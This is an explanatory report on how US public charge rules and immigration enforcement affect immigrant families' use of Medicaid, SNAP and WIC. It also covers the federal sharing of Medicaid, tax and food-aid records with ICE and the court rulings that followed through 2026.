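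In the California survey, 27 percent of green card holders and 42 percent of other noncitizens reported avoiding benefits, although the rule generally did not apply to green card holders. These figures are much higher than most of Urban's, but the California question had no time limit and covered only people with low incomes. A person who skipped food aid once in 2009, for example, would count only in the California survey.

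The California researchers also found that, among people who had avoided programs in the past year, 37 percent were uninsured and 54 percent had trouble affording enough food, compared with 16 and 36 percent of those who had not. Going without SNAP can certainly leave a family short of food, but families already short of food are also more likely to face the decision whether to use SNAP, so the gap overstates the harm that avoidance causes. Using data from 2025, UCLA Center for Health Policy Research's *Avoiding Public Programs Due to Immigration Concerns Associated with Worse Access* (2026) found that more low-income immigrant adults in the state were avoiding programs, and that avoidance was still associated with worse access to care and insecure food and housing.

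### What a yes can mean

Urban's 2018 question covered "they or a family member," so its result is not the share of individuals who went without benefits. In families of four, for example, if 13.7 percent of adults answered yes, the share of individuals who went without could be anywhere from 3.4 percent (one person in each affected family) to 13.7 percent (all four). The question also didn't measure how much a family gave up. A family that skipped a housing application but kept SNAP and Medicaid would answer yes, as would a family that left every program.

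The questions also supply the motive, so respondents have to accept or reject the behavior and the reason together. KFF's 2025 results on medical care suggest how much this can matter. Among people who had skipped or postponed care, 63 percent cited cost or lack of insurance, 42 percent could not find services at a suitable time or place, and 19 percent cited immigration concerns. That last group was 5 percent of all immigrant adults, but 14 percent answered yes to the direct question about avoiding care because of immigration concerns. The direct question also included family members and covered a slightly different period, so the wording of the motive can't explain the whole gap between these two reasonable measures of the same fear.

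Ordinary obstacles may explain some of the avoidance that people attribute to fear. In the 2021 Urban survey, among adults with children who had applied for or used a program, 51.3 percent of those in immigrant families reported trouble enrolling, compared with 43.5 percent of those in families where everyone was born in the United States. Haley and colleagues also found that, among those who had dealt with program staff, 17.6 percent of adults in immigrant families felt that staff had judged or treated them unfairly because of race or ethnicity, compared with 10.2 percent in the other families. A parent who never returns to an office after being humiliated there might later give fear as the reason, and fear might be part of it.

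Frightened people may also refuse to answer surveys. Someone who won't give a Medicaid office her address has little reason to tell a pollster that her husband is undocumented. Urban draws its sample from a standing online panel, whose members have already agreed to answer questions about themselves, and warns that its statistical weights reduce the resulting bias but do not eliminate it. If the most fearful families are missing, the surveys understate avoidance. Others may take part but claim a safer immigration status than they have, so some of their avoidance would be counted under green card holders and citizens.

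Language also limits who these surveys reach. Urban offers its survey only in English and Spanish. KFF offered six languages in 2025, but 1,310 of its 1,805 respondents chose English and 431 chose Spanish. Only 38 answered in Chinese, 21 in Korean and 5 in Vietnamese, and nobody used the Haitian Creole version. The surveys therefore provide little information about people who would need an interpreter to apply for benefits.

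These weaknesses affect the estimated rate of avoidance more than the pattern of who avoided benefits. Urban, KFF and the California researchers used different samples and questions, but all found the highest rates among people who lacked secure immigration status or lived with someone who lacked it, higher rates among parents, and some avoidance among families the rule did not cover. Bias alone is unlikely to have produced the same order in all of them. Enrollment records are a better guide to how many people actually left or never joined a program.

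### What the general public accepts

A March 2026 poll partly supports the prediction, drawn from contextual integrity, that even citizens with no immigrant relatives will object when ICE uses Medicaid files. *Survey Finds Bipartisan Consensus that Immigration Enforcement Should Not Cause Fear* (Pish, 2026) reports that the opinion research firm PerryUndem asked a nationally representative sample of 1,133 adults ten questions. Most agreed that the government should not use Medicaid data to identify or locate immigrants for deportation. Most also said they would be concerned if ICE's actions led citizens in immigrant families to avoid applying for public benefits.

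PerryUndem ran the poll with the Protecting Immigrant Families coalition, which campaigns on these issues, so the choice and wording of questions may have favored its positions. Still, respondents' answers varied by place. While 68 percent thought ICE should not be allowed to arrest people in schools, only 54 percent said so of nonprofits that provide social services such as housing.

Some citizens outside immigrant families may want ICE kept away from Medicaid files partly because they worry about themselves. Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Concern About Immigration Enforcement in US Communities Extends Beyond Immigrant Families* (2026) describes 2025 Urban survey data on adults who knew of enforcement activity in their community. Among these adults, 36 percent of those in families with only US-born members worried about encounters with immigration authorities, compared with 71 percent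 of those in immigrant families. Other citizens may object strongly to ICE seeing the files but still fill in their own Medicaid form completely, because they see no danger in it for themselves.

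## Enrollment before and after the public charge changes

KFF's *Potential “Chilling Effects” of Public Charge and Other Immigration Policies* (2025) reports that between 2016 and 2019, participation in Medicaid and CHIP fell by 18 percent among low-income citizen children who lived with a noncitizen and by 8 percent among those in households with only citizens. The economy was improving in those years, so some families no longer needed help. A difference-in-differences estimate accounts for this by subtracting the second decline from the first. Assuming both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the estimated effect of the public charge rule is a loss of 100 children from the first group for every 1,000 enrolled in 2016.

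The rule caused the 10-point gap only if participation would have fallen by the same percentage in both groups without it. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption. They can't observe 2019 without the rule, so they check whether participation changed by similar percentages in both groups in earlier years. The assumption would fail if, for example, a strong job market raised immigrant parents' wages faster than other parents' wages. It would also fail if something else frightened immigrant families at the same time, and immigration enforcement did become more visible in these years.

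Fear must also not have affected the comparison group. If some Hispanic citizens left Medicaid out of fear, as they left SNAP under Secure Communities, the 8 percent already includes some avoidance and the 10-point estimate is too low. The groups also need to keep the same kinds of members. When a mother becomes a citizen, her children may move from the first group to the second, and a raise can move a family out of the low-income sample.

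The 10 points are also a difference between two percentage declines, while most of the studies below measure changes in the share of all children who are enrolled. Suppose that 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second had coverage in 2016. Declines of 18 and 8 percent would lower those shares by 10.8 and 3.2 percentage points, a difference of 7.6 points rather than 10. One estimate can therefore look smaller than another just because it is in a different unit.

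### Census data from 2016 to 2019

The two percentages come from the Migration Policy Institute's *Anticipated “Chilling Effects” of the Public-Charge Rule Are Real* (Capps, Fix and Batalova, 2020). It used the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey of households, and defined low-income families as those with incomes below twice the poverty level. Citizen children who lived with a noncitizen left SNAP, Medicaid and cash aid about twice as fast as children in citizen-only households. Among low-income noncitizens, the declines sped up in the last year of the data.

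| Change in participation, low-income noncitizens | 2016–17 | 2017–18 | 2018–19 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | −12% | −11% | −19% | −37% |
| Medicaid and CHIP | −4% | −6% | −12% | −20% |

The timing fits the rule, which the government proposed in October 2018, but SNAP participation among these noncitizens had already fallen by 22 percent by 2018. If the last year's decline had stayed at 11 percent, the total decline would still have been about 30 percent. Rumors may explain some of the early decline, since a draft order on public charge leaked in January 2017. The economy and enforcement may also explain some of it. The Migration Policy Institute attributes the chilling effect to the rule and other administration policies together.

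Participation fell even less among naturalized citizens than among people born in the United States. This is evidence against the idea that the job market simply favored immigrants, but naturalized citizens tend to be older and have higher incomes than noncitizens, so the boom may have affected them differently.

The noncitizen figures are also counts of participants, which can fall because the group shrinks. If the number of low-income noncitizens had dropped by 15 percent, for example, a 37 percent fall in the number on SNAP would mean that the share of them on SNAP fell by only 26 percent.

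Watson tracks SNAP use in mixed-citizenship and all-citizen households and finds that families with immigrant members reduced their use of SNAP, cash aid and Medicaid before the government enforced the 2019 rule. Econofact's *Will the Public Charge Rule Reduce Safety Net Expenditures?* (2020) covers households with children in poverty. Between March 2018 and March 2019, SNAP participation fell in households with immigrants but rose slightly in those without. A general improvement in the economy should have lowered participation in both groups, so it explains this contrast less easily than it would explain two declines of different sizes. But the survey measure covers the previous 12 months, so about half of the period reported in March 2019 came before the government proposed the rule in October 2018. According to the article, policy, the economy or survey noise could account for some of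 the change.

### County records after the announcement

Researchers can use state enrollment records to measure program use without asking people about it. In *Spreading Fear*, Barofsky, Vargas and colleagues (2020) collected monthly counts of enrolled children by county from January 2015 to June 2019. They compared counties with many noncitizens to counties with few, before and after the administration announced its plan in September 2018. Their estimates adjust for the season, local unemployment and differences between states in each year.

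The study estimated that the share of children on Medicaid fell by a further 0.10 percentage points for each additional percentage point of noncitizens in a county's population. At that rate, the share would fall by one percentage point more in a county where 15 percent of residents were noncitizens than in one where 5 percent were. The study also covered WIC, which provides food and nutrition support to pregnant women, new mothers and children under five.

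| Program | States | Change per point of noncitizen share | 95% confidence interval | Implied national decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | California, New Jersey, Tennessee, Texas, Washington | −0.10 | −0.189 to −0.007 | 260,000 children |
| SNAP | Texas | −0.08 | −0.211 to 0.052 | 149,000 children |
| WIC | California, Washington | −0.06 | −0.113 to −0.007 | 21,000 children |

The SNAP interval includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that SNAP enrollment fell because of the announcement. The Medicaid interval barely excludes zero, and scaling it to the whole country in the same way gives a range of about 20,000 to 500,000 children.

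The drop in WIC enrollment is the most surprising result, because noncitizen children could get WIC whatever their status and the proposed rule did not penalize its use. WIC enrollment fell by 0.73 percent of its average level for each percentage point of noncitizen share, compared with 0.22 percent for Medicaid. Part of this difference comes from the choice of states, but in California and Washington alone, the proportional decline was still more than twice as large for WIC as for Medicaid. Barofsky and colleagues suggest that this is because WIC admits undocumented immigrants and others without green cards, who may be the most afraid. They may have worried more about deportation than about a green card application.

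*Putting out the 'unwelcome mat'*, a study of the same announcement, also found that enrollment fell among noncitizens whom the rule exempted. Enrollment counts can't show whether these people misunderstood or distrusted the exemptions.

Barofsky and colleagues counted articles mentioning "public charge" in Spanish-language news outlets and found a large jump in September 2018, when the announcement was made, but no similar jump after the January 2017 leak. They found no other major change in policies affecting immigrants that coincided with the announcement. Before the announcement, enrollment had followed similar trends in counties with high, middle and low shares of noncitizens.

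But the study's data show only where enrollment fell, not which families left. The researchers also had no 2019 population estimates, so they used the 2018 figures. If immigrant families with children moved away from a county in early 2019, they would look like families leaving Medicaid. On the other hand, the method misses any avoidance that was equally common in every county, so the national total could be too low.

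### Citizen children and their parents' status

Butcher, Hu and Perry (2024), in *The Public Charge Rule and Program Participation Among U.S. Citizens*, also used the American Community Survey but grouped U.S.-born children by their parents' citizenship, leaving out children of naturalized parents. The boy in the example would belong with the children of single noncitizen parents, and his comparison group would be children of U.S.-born single parents.

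They also compared families that were alike in other ways. Children with two noncitizen parents were 14.8 percentage points more likely to live in a household on SNAP than children with two US-born parents. After they adjusted for family size, the parents' education and age, race, state, year and a few other characteristics, the difference was only 2.5 points. Without these adjustments, changes in who the families are could therefore easily look like changes in behavior.

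The table shows how much participation changed relative to the comparison group after these adjustments, in percentage points.

| US-born children with | SNAP, 2016–17 | SNAP, 2018–19 | Medicaid: statistically significant drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two noncitizen parents | −2.8 | −4.3 | −1.6 in 2018–19 and −1.3 in 2019–20 |
| One noncitizen and one US-born parent | −2.3 | −2.1 | 2016–17 only |
| A single noncitizen parent | −3.3 | −3.4 | 2019–20 only |

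Every SNAP estimate in the table is statistically significant, but for two of the three groups, the drop in 2018–19 was almost the same as the drop two years earlier, when there was only a leaked draft. The Medicaid declines are smaller and occur in different years for different families, perhaps because the samples of mixed couples and single parents are too small to detect modest changes.

The earlier trend is a bigger problem for the SNAP results. The difference in SNAP use between children with two noncitizen parents and those with two US-born parents grew from 2009 to 2014, after the financial crisis, then shrank until 2019. It grew again when the pandemic began, just as the government started to apply the rule. This suggests that noncitizen families' use of SNAP rises and falls more with the economy than US-born families' use does. If so, some of the decline before 2019 would have happened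 without the rule, and the 4.3-point estimate probably overstates the rule's effect.

*The Real Consequences of Symbolic Social Policies*, an *International Migration Review* article that uses the same survey, reports similar findings. In 2019, Medicaid use fell among low-income households with noncitizens compared with citizen-only households, and it fell more among children. SNAP use also fell, but the researchers could not rule out that it was already following different trends in the two groups.

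A family may give up a citizen child's SNAP even if only the parent's benefits count in a public charge decision. Butcher and colleagues point out that SNAP pays a household according to how many of its members qualify and apply. If an eligible noncitizen parent stops claiming for herself, the smaller payment may no longer be worth the trouble of applying. In the threshold formula, B falls while c stays the same, so the citizen child can lose food aid even when his parent fully understands the rule.

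The researchers also looked at Medicare, the federal health insurance for people 65 and over, which the 2019 rule did not count. If immigrant families had become afraid of all government programs, older citizens who lived with noncitizens should have been less likely to sign up than before. At age 65, Medicare coverage rises by 71 percentage points among citizens who live only with other citizens, and by 6.8 points less among those who live with a noncitizen. But this gap did not change significantly from year to year.

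Butcher and colleagues take this as a sign that parents were reacting to the rule and not to government in general. The evidence is useful but limited, since only about 5 percent of citizens in their sixties live with a noncitizen and the survey could miss a small change. Their interpretation also has to account for the decline in WIC, which was exempt too. Perhaps families saw WIC as welfare, much like SNAP, and Medicare as something a retired person had earned. If so, their fear depended more on how they saw a program than on whether the rule listed it.

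### Enforcement without a new benefit rule

Before 2017, researchers had found that immigration enforcement reduced the use of benefits. Butcher and colleagues summarize a 2014 study in which Watson measured enforcement as the number of "deportable aliens" in an area divided by its noncitizen population. Watson estimated that the average rise in enforcement from 1994 to 2000 lowered Medicaid participation by 8.7 percentage points among children of noncitizen mothers in households of low socioeconomic status. The rise had no effect on children whose mothers were citizens. The 1996 law that cut immigrants' access to benefits can't easily explain why participation fell more where enforcement rose more, because the law was national.

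Alsan and Yang could separate the effects of enforcement from those of national events more easily in their study of Secure Communities, because counties joined the program at different times, starting in 2008. When local police arrested someone, the program automatically sent the person's fingerprints to the FBI and then to DHS, which checked for immigration violations. A recession or a new national rule would affect counties with and without the program, so it could not easily explain a drop in SNAP enrollment that followed the program from county to county. The public charge announcement reached every county on the same day, so no study of it has this advantage.

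In both cases, people left benefit programs in response to enforcement, not to the public charge rules. The government ended Secure Communities in 2014 and brought it back in 2017. Its return may help explain why SNAP use among children of noncitizens fell between 2016 and 2017, well before the public charge proposal.

### Why the estimates disagree

The largest figure for the decline in SNAP participation comes from the Food Research & Action Center, an anti-hunger advocacy group. CSPI's *Comment on Public Charge Ground of Inadmissibility* (2025) quotes the group as saying that between fiscal years 2018 and 2019, participation fell by 22.5 percent, or more than 718,000 children, among citizen children living with a noncitizen. The percentage decline was five times as large as in citizen-only households. Some of these children would have left SNAP anyway, and subtracting the citizen-only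 decline of about 4.5 percent leaves roughly 570,000.

This is still almost four times the 149,000 implied by the Texas records, and above the high end of that study's interval, about 400,000. The methods measure different things. The county comparison counts only the additional decline in places with more noncitizens, so it would miss a fall in SNAP enrollment that was the same across Texas. It also stops in June 2019 and uses one state to represent the country.

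Survey errors may also account for some of the disagreement. Snyder and Watson (2026), in *Immigrant public benefit participation*, correct their survey figures upward for SNAP, Medicaid and cash aid because people report less use than agency records show. If the rate of underreporting stays constant, it has little effect on a difference-in-differences estimate in percentages, because it lowers the figures for both years by the same proportion. But fear may make people less willing to admit that they use benefits, especially in a government survey. Suppose half of a group has Medicaid in both 2016 and 2019, and 90 percent of these people report it in the first year but only 80 percent in the second. Measured coverage would fall from 45 to 40 percent even though actual coverage had not changed. That 11 percent decline is slightly more than the 10-point gap at the start of this section.

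False answers about citizenship can have a similar effect. If a noncitizen on SNAP starts reporting that she is a citizen, her household is counted in the comparison group instead. Participation then appears to fall in the noncitizen group and rise in the comparison group. The survey also has no question about legal status, so Snyder and Watson have to estimate which noncitizens are undocumented from their other characteristics. Researchers who want to compare exempt immigrants with those who face the public charge test have to make similar guesses.

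The county study has neither of these problems with reported enrollment, and it still found declines in Medicaid and WIC enrollment. So a change in how people answer surveys can't explain all of the avoidance, but it could easily have inflated the survey estimates.

Results also depend on whether a study counts households or individuals. Snyder and Watson find that households with at least one noncitizen use SNAP more than all-citizen households do, mainly because of their citizen members. Individual noncitizens use it less than citizens do. Butcher and colleagues count a child as receiving SNAP if anyone in the household does, so they would see no change if a mother gave up her own share and kept her son's.

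The evidence for a chilling effect on Medicaid enrollment is fairly good, although the size of the effect is uncertain. SNAP enrollment shows larger raw declines, but the evidence that the rule caused them is weaker. Neither set of studies provides much evidence about the rule's effects once it was in force. USCIS applied it for only about a year, almost entirely during the pandemic, when families suddenly needed more help and states generally could not remove people from Medicaid.

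### How the 2026 forecasts work

To predict how many people will leave a program, forecasters multiply the number who might leave by the share they expect to leave. For the 2026 rule, KFF counts 13.5 million people on Medicaid or CHIP who are noncitizens or live with one, including 5.6 million citizen children. It assumes that 10, 20 or 30 percent will leave, which gives a range of 1.4 million to 4.1 million people, including 560,000 to 1.7 million citizen children. At the same rates, another 166,000 to 498,000 of the 1.7 million uninsured people who qualify but have not enrolled would stay away.

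DHS expects far fewer people to leave. It estimates that about 6.6 million enrollees live in a household with a noncitizen and that 10.3 percent of them will leave or not enroll. DHS (2025) explained the method in the proposed rule, and KFF gives the enrollment totals used for the final rule. The intermediate results below are calculated from those rounded totals.

| Step in the DHS method | Medicaid | CHIP |
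|---|---|---|
| Average enrollment, fiscal years 2019 to 2024 | 75 million people | 7 million people |
| Divide by 2.54, the average US household size | 29.5 million households | 2.8 million households |
| Assume that 6.61 percent include a noncitizen | 1.95 million households | 180,000 households |
| Multiply by 3.12, the average size of foreign-born households | 6.1 million people | 570,000 people |
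| Assume that 10.3 percent leave or do not enroll | 630,000 people | 60,000 people |

At nearly the same rate of about 10 percent, KFF expects twice as many people to leave as DHS does because it counts a population twice as large. KFF's high estimate is about six times the DHS figure because it also uses a rate almost three times as high.

The 6.61 percent is the noncitizen share of the US population, which KFF mistakenly describes as the foreign-born share. DHS calculates it in its footnotes by dividing 21,975,173 noncitizens by 332,387,540 people. The foreign-born share also includes naturalized citizens and is about twice as high. CSPI puts immigrants at roughly 13 percent of the population.

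DHS uses the right group, but it applies that group's share of the population to the number of households. Suppose there are ten households of four people each, and four of the households include one noncitizen. Noncitizens are then 10 percent of the people, but 40 percent of the households include one. Because the average household has 2.54 people, the DHS shortcut gives the right number only if households with noncitizens average 2.54 noncitizens each. DHS uses an average of 3.12 people for these households, which would leave an average of only 0.58 citizens in each. The mother and her son, one noncitizen and one citizen, don't fit that pattern.

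DHS acknowledges that the two shares may differ, but it expects the shortcut to overcount households because noncitizens tend to live together. It would overcount only if noncitizens lived in groups of more than 2.54 on average. KFF avoids the problem by checking whether anyone in each household in the 2024 American Community Survey reports being a noncitizen. Its 13.5 million would be about 16 percent of the 82 million enrollees that DHS starts with, while the DHS method gives 8 percent. KFF's population estimate is better, although it depends on people reporting their citizenship and coverage correctly.

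Children are a less likely explanation for the gap, because the DHS total of 75 million probably includes them. Barofsky and colleagues put Medicaid enrollment at about 73 million people in 2018 and the number of children on Medicaid and CHIP at almost 30 million in 2019, so 75 million is too many to be adults alone. KFF nevertheless says that DHS counted only adults on Medicaid, which also seems to be the meaning of a garbled DHS footnote.

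The disenrollment rates are less reliable than the population counts. DHS gets 10.3 percent by taking the midpoint between 3.3 and 17.3 percent. For the low figure, it divides 727,192 green card applications a year by the noncitizen population, assuming that every applicant's household would drop its benefits and no other household would. DHS used much the same method to get 2.5 percent for the 2019 rule and 3.1 percent for the 2022 rule. The research on exempt families shows that households other than applicants' also drop benefits.

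DHS gets its high figure by averaging results from several surveys and reports. It doesn't give the calculation, but the twelve percentages it quotes from them average 17.1, so it probably did something similar. Four of the twelve are for different reasons that adults gave for avoiding benefits in the same 2021 survey, and many of those adults gave more than one reason. Two others, 15 and 35 percent, are the rates assumed in KFF's *Estimated Impacts of Final Public Charge Inadmissibility Rule on Immigrants*, a forecast that between 2.0 and 4.7 million people could leave Medicaid and CHIP under the 2019 rule. DHS presents the forecast as a finding about what the rule did.

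KFF takes its low rate from DHS, so the two forecasts aren't independent. Its middle rate of 20 percent comes from its own 2025 survey, in which about that share of immigrant adults living with a noncitizen said they had stopped using a food, housing or health program. Applying that rate to everyone on Medicaid in these households assumes that a family that dropped any program dropped Medicaid for every member. Some families would have given up only SNAP, and others would have kept the children covered. The high rate of 30 percent allows for events after the survey, including the rule itself and the government's notice that it would share Medicaid data with ICE.

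The 10-point gap from 2016 to 2019 somewhat supports the low end of KFF's range for citizen children. But that gap built up over three years and includes the effects of enforcement. The new rule may frighten people more than the old one did, because it gives officers more discretion and comes when fear of enforcement is already high.

In the proposed rule, DHS also estimated that about 950,000 people would leave or not enroll in Medicaid, CHIP, SNAP or two cash programs, and that 35,000 households would do the same with rental assistance. This would reduce federal spending on benefits by $5.29 billion a year and state spending by $3.68 billion. DHS says the public charge test doesn't cover most of these people. If its household shortcut misses half of the affected population, these totals are too low by a similar proportion.

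### Enrollment since September 2026

By early December 2026, the rule had been in force for less than three months, and researchers had not yet published enrollment figures that could show its effect on immigrant families. KFF's *New Public Charge Guidance Leaves Key Questions Unanswered* (2026) gives another forecast, that the guidance will deepen the chilling effect.

SNAP enrollment is falling quickly for other reasons. Schanzenbach (2026) reports in *Why Is SNAP Enrollment Falling So Fast?* that 5.5 million fewer people received SNAP a year after the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law of July 2025. The public charge rule took effect about two months after that year ended, so the rule in force can't have caused the decline. But the proposal was public from November 2025 and may have kept some families away. Enrollment in Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program, also fell in 2025.

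The budget law makes it much harder to measure the rule's effect. It ended SNAP eligibility for some immigrants with humanitarian protection, and KFF notes that it will also make fewer lawfully present immigrants eligible for federally funded health coverage. Participation would fall faster in households with noncitizens than in citizen-only households even if nobody were afraid, and a simple difference-in-differences estimate would count those losses as a chilling effect.

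Researchers could avoid some of this by studying only citizen children, whose eligibility does not depend on their parents' immigration status. That would work fairly well for Medicaid but less well for SNAP, because a household's payment shrinks when a parent loses eligibility, and some families may decide that the child's share isn't worth another application.

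## What happened when health, tax and other records were reused

Under the public charge test, an immigrant supplies most of the evidence herself when she applies for a green card. In 2025, the federal government began sharing with ICE addresses that people had given to health and tax agencies, so that ICE could find people to deport. These cases are a closer guide than public charge to what could happen to conversations that an AI company stores, because the government passed on the information itself.

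### The promise about Medicaid records

In October 2013, as enrollment under the Affordable Care Act began, ICE said in a memo that it would not use information from health coverage applications for immigration enforcement. HealthCare.gov, the federal enrollment website, carried a similar message, according to *Medicaid Data Sharing with ICE* (2026) by CHLPI, a health law center at Harvard. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) also promised on its website to use personal information only to run its health programs, according to KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026).

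These promises were only policies, and under a federal statute, information in any federal agency's records about the identity and location of noncitizens "shall be made available" to immigration authorities on request. In a footnote to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria later doubted that CMS could have kept its promise against the wishes of DHS. The promise lasted almost twelve years because ICE chose not to use the data.

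States report to CMS when Medicaid pays a hospital for an undocumented immigrant's emergency care. So the mother's brother could be in the federal records because he was treated after a car accident, even if he has never had health coverage.

### The 2025 agreement with ICE

In June 2025, ICE gave CMS a list of noncitizens, received data on them and loaded it into its own systems, according to an ICE memo that CHLPI describes. News reports that month said the government had shared data on millions of noncitizen enrollees in California, Illinois, Washington State and the District of Columbia.

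The agencies signed a formal agreement on July 9. It gave ICE direct access to a database with records on more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. KFF reports that selected ICE employees would have renewable access for two months at a time. The agreement listed ten kinds of data, including Social Security numbers and race. Another passage mentioned bank account details, email addresses and IP addresses, which can reveal roughly where someone was when they went online. The agreement didn't limit ICE to noncitizens' records, so ICE could have looked up both the boy and his uncle.

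Twenty states had already sued on July 1. On August 12, Judge Chhabria barred CMS from sharing their Medicaid data for immigration enforcement and barred DHS from using the data it already had. He objected that the agencies had dropped a promise that states, hospitals and patients relied on, without considering the damage to Medicaid or whether ICE needed more than the addresses of people in the country illegally. He did not think such sharing was unlawful in itself. In September, he extended the protection to Kentucky and Wisconsin.

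### The government's reasons

The August ruling left the agencies free to try again with a better explanation. ICE withdrew its 2013 promise in October, and CMS published a notice on November 25 that it would share Medicaid data with ICE once the injunction ended.

ICE mainly argued that Congress had already decided the question by giving DHS a right to other agencies' information. It added that noncitizens must generally report their addresses to DHS, so Medicaid data would only give DHS information it was already entitled to have. ICE wanted current contact details to make enforcement more effective. It also considered people who had trusted the old promise, but concluded that the interests of those in the country illegally deserved "little to no weight."

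On December 29, Chhabria, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, accepted most of this in a second order. He called the agencies' documents "hardly masterpieces" but found their reasoning good enough for basic contact information. To break its promise, even to people who handed over their information years earlier, an agency only has to show that it thought about those who relied on it.

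ICE's argument is weakest for people who are in the country lawfully. Even if the brother has no claim to keep his address from DHS, his nephew is a citizen who may lose health coverage because the family is afraid to fill out the form. ICE also gave little weight to the states' separate concerns, which it treated as a consequence of the scheme Congress had created.

### What CMS may share, and from which states

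The December order protects data from the 22 states that sued. They are every New England state except New Hampshire; New York, New Jersey, Delaware and Maryland; Illinois, Michigan, Wisconsin, Minnesota and Kentucky; and, farther west, Washington, Oregon, California, Nevada, Arizona, New Mexico, Colorado and Hawaii. CMS can share data from other states as the July agreement and November notice describe.

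| | The 22 states that sued | The other 28 states and the District of Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data | Only noncitizens who are not lawfully residing in the United States | The agreement sets no limit by citizenship or status |
| Which fields | Citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth, Medicaid ID | Name, address, phone number, date of birth, Medicaid ID, Social Security number, sex, locality, ethnicity, race |
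| Further information | ICE must ask the judge to change the order | ICE may ask CMS case by case |

If the mother lives in Texas, which did not sue, the injunction doesn't stop CMS from giving ICE her son's address, which is also hers. If she lives in California, CMS can't give ICE his record because he is a citizen. The government had told Chhabria at a December hearing that ICE could obtain data only on people who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, but it later wrote that the policy did "not preclude the possibility" of getting data on citizens.

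The order also forbids CMS to share permitted data that it can't separate from forbidden data. In January 2026, KFF doubted that CMS could separate the two. The version of the database that researchers use has no code for undocumented people. The closest code covers people who qualify only for emergency care, including green card holders in their first five years and many people on temporary visas. If Medicaid paid for emergency care for both the mother and her brother, they could have the same code, although she is in the country lawfully and he is not. CMS may have better data than researchers do, but immigration status can change after a state sends in a record.

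### What happened after sharing resumed

The first injunction expired on January 5, 2026, and sharing could resume under the new limits (CT Mirror, 2026). Two days later, CMS sent ICE a dataset covering millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) describes both transfers and what followed.

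The states complained to the court on March 26, and on April 9 the government admitted improperly sharing the Minnesota data. At a hearing on April 30, the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' data for immigration enforcement until Chhabria clarified his order (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). He ordered a temporary pause in late May.

ICE was supposed to delete the files it should not have received. In July, the Justice Department told the court that CMS had mistakenly sent the January dataset to ICE again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. An ICE official said that staff had deleted this second copy and had not used it for law enforcement. A day later, ICE searched more widely and found that about six users still had the original. The official said he knew of no other copies but acknowledged that it was hard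 to be sure ICE had found every version.

By then, ICE had also passed the January dataset to Palantir, a data analytics company. Palantir runs an app called ELITE, which shows agents the addresses of people they may be able to deport. When the states asked how the government had ensured its contractors deleted the data, the government answered that ICE had shared the file in a Microsoft Teams chat and that the file was no longer there. Removing the file from the chat would not delete a copy someone had already downloaded. Palantir later told NPR that it had purged the dataset.

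These were failures to follow a court order that named five permitted fields. They don't show that ICE arrested anyone because of the January file. But the mother has to assess the risk before she applies. Even a clear rule and an active judge did not keep her information from people who weren't supposed to have it.

On September 3, 2026, Judge Chhabria ruled that ICE can't have Medicaid data on immigrants with valid, unexpired visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. The Justice Department had asked for access to data on almost every noncitizen without permanent status. Chhabria was skeptical about including people with Temporary Protected Status, which shields people from countries in crisis, or Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, which shields some people who came as children. He told the two sides to agree on the scope of the injunction,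 as Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* also reported.

The ruling protects the mother in the 22 states while her visa is valid. To apply it, CMS would need to know which visas have expired, but the immigration fields that KFF lists don't include an expiry date.

### Tax records

Congress gave tax records stronger protection after the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of taxpayer information. It barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing that information with other agencies unless they met strict conditions. Many undocumented immigrants file tax returns, often with a taxpayer number that the IRS issues to people who can't get a Social Security number.

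In April 2025, the IRS and DHS agreed on a procedure for sharing taxpayers' addresses with ICE. The IRS began processing ICE's requests in July. The requests covered as many as 1.28 million people, and the IRS had shared 47,289 records by the time a judge blocked the policy that November (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). ICE therefore received addresses for about 3.7 percent of those people. That is above the 2.8 percent threshold in the earlier example, but receiving an address doesn't mean ICE has arrested the person. Taxpayers also can't know whether they are on the list.

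The law required ICE to include each taxpayer's address in its request, but the IRS's system accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real ZIP code. On September 8, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the block. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure automated the review of millions of records without checking whether each request met the legal conditions. The administration had argued that the block hindered law enforcement, and she replied that it should take that complaint to Congress.

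All three appeals court judges agreed to uphold the block on the IRS-ICE agreement to share taxpayer data (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). The case is not over, because they were ruling on a preliminary injunction and found only that the sharing likely broke the law, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

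ICE wanted much the same information from Medicaid and the IRS, a current address, but the courts reached different results because the laws differ. For Medicaid data, the general immigration statute favored sharing, and the agencies mainly had to explain their decision to share. For tax data, Congress had specifically prohibited sharing, and the agencies could not waive that prohibition. Even so, it was enforced only after someone sued and won, and by then the IRS had sent more than 47,000 records.

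### Food aid and other state records

The federal government has also demanded SNAP records from the states. A district court found the demand likely unlawful because the government had said it intended to use the data for purposes unrelated to SNAP. The government then made a new demand and again threatened to withhold administrative funding from states that refused, according to the California Attorney General's Office. As with tax records, the states won because they could point to a limit on how the government may use the records.

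In another case, a federal judge in New York refused in September 2026 to block a plan by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of CMS, to share aid recipients' information with other agencies, including DHS. The judge ruled that the nonprofits that sued had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm (Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*).

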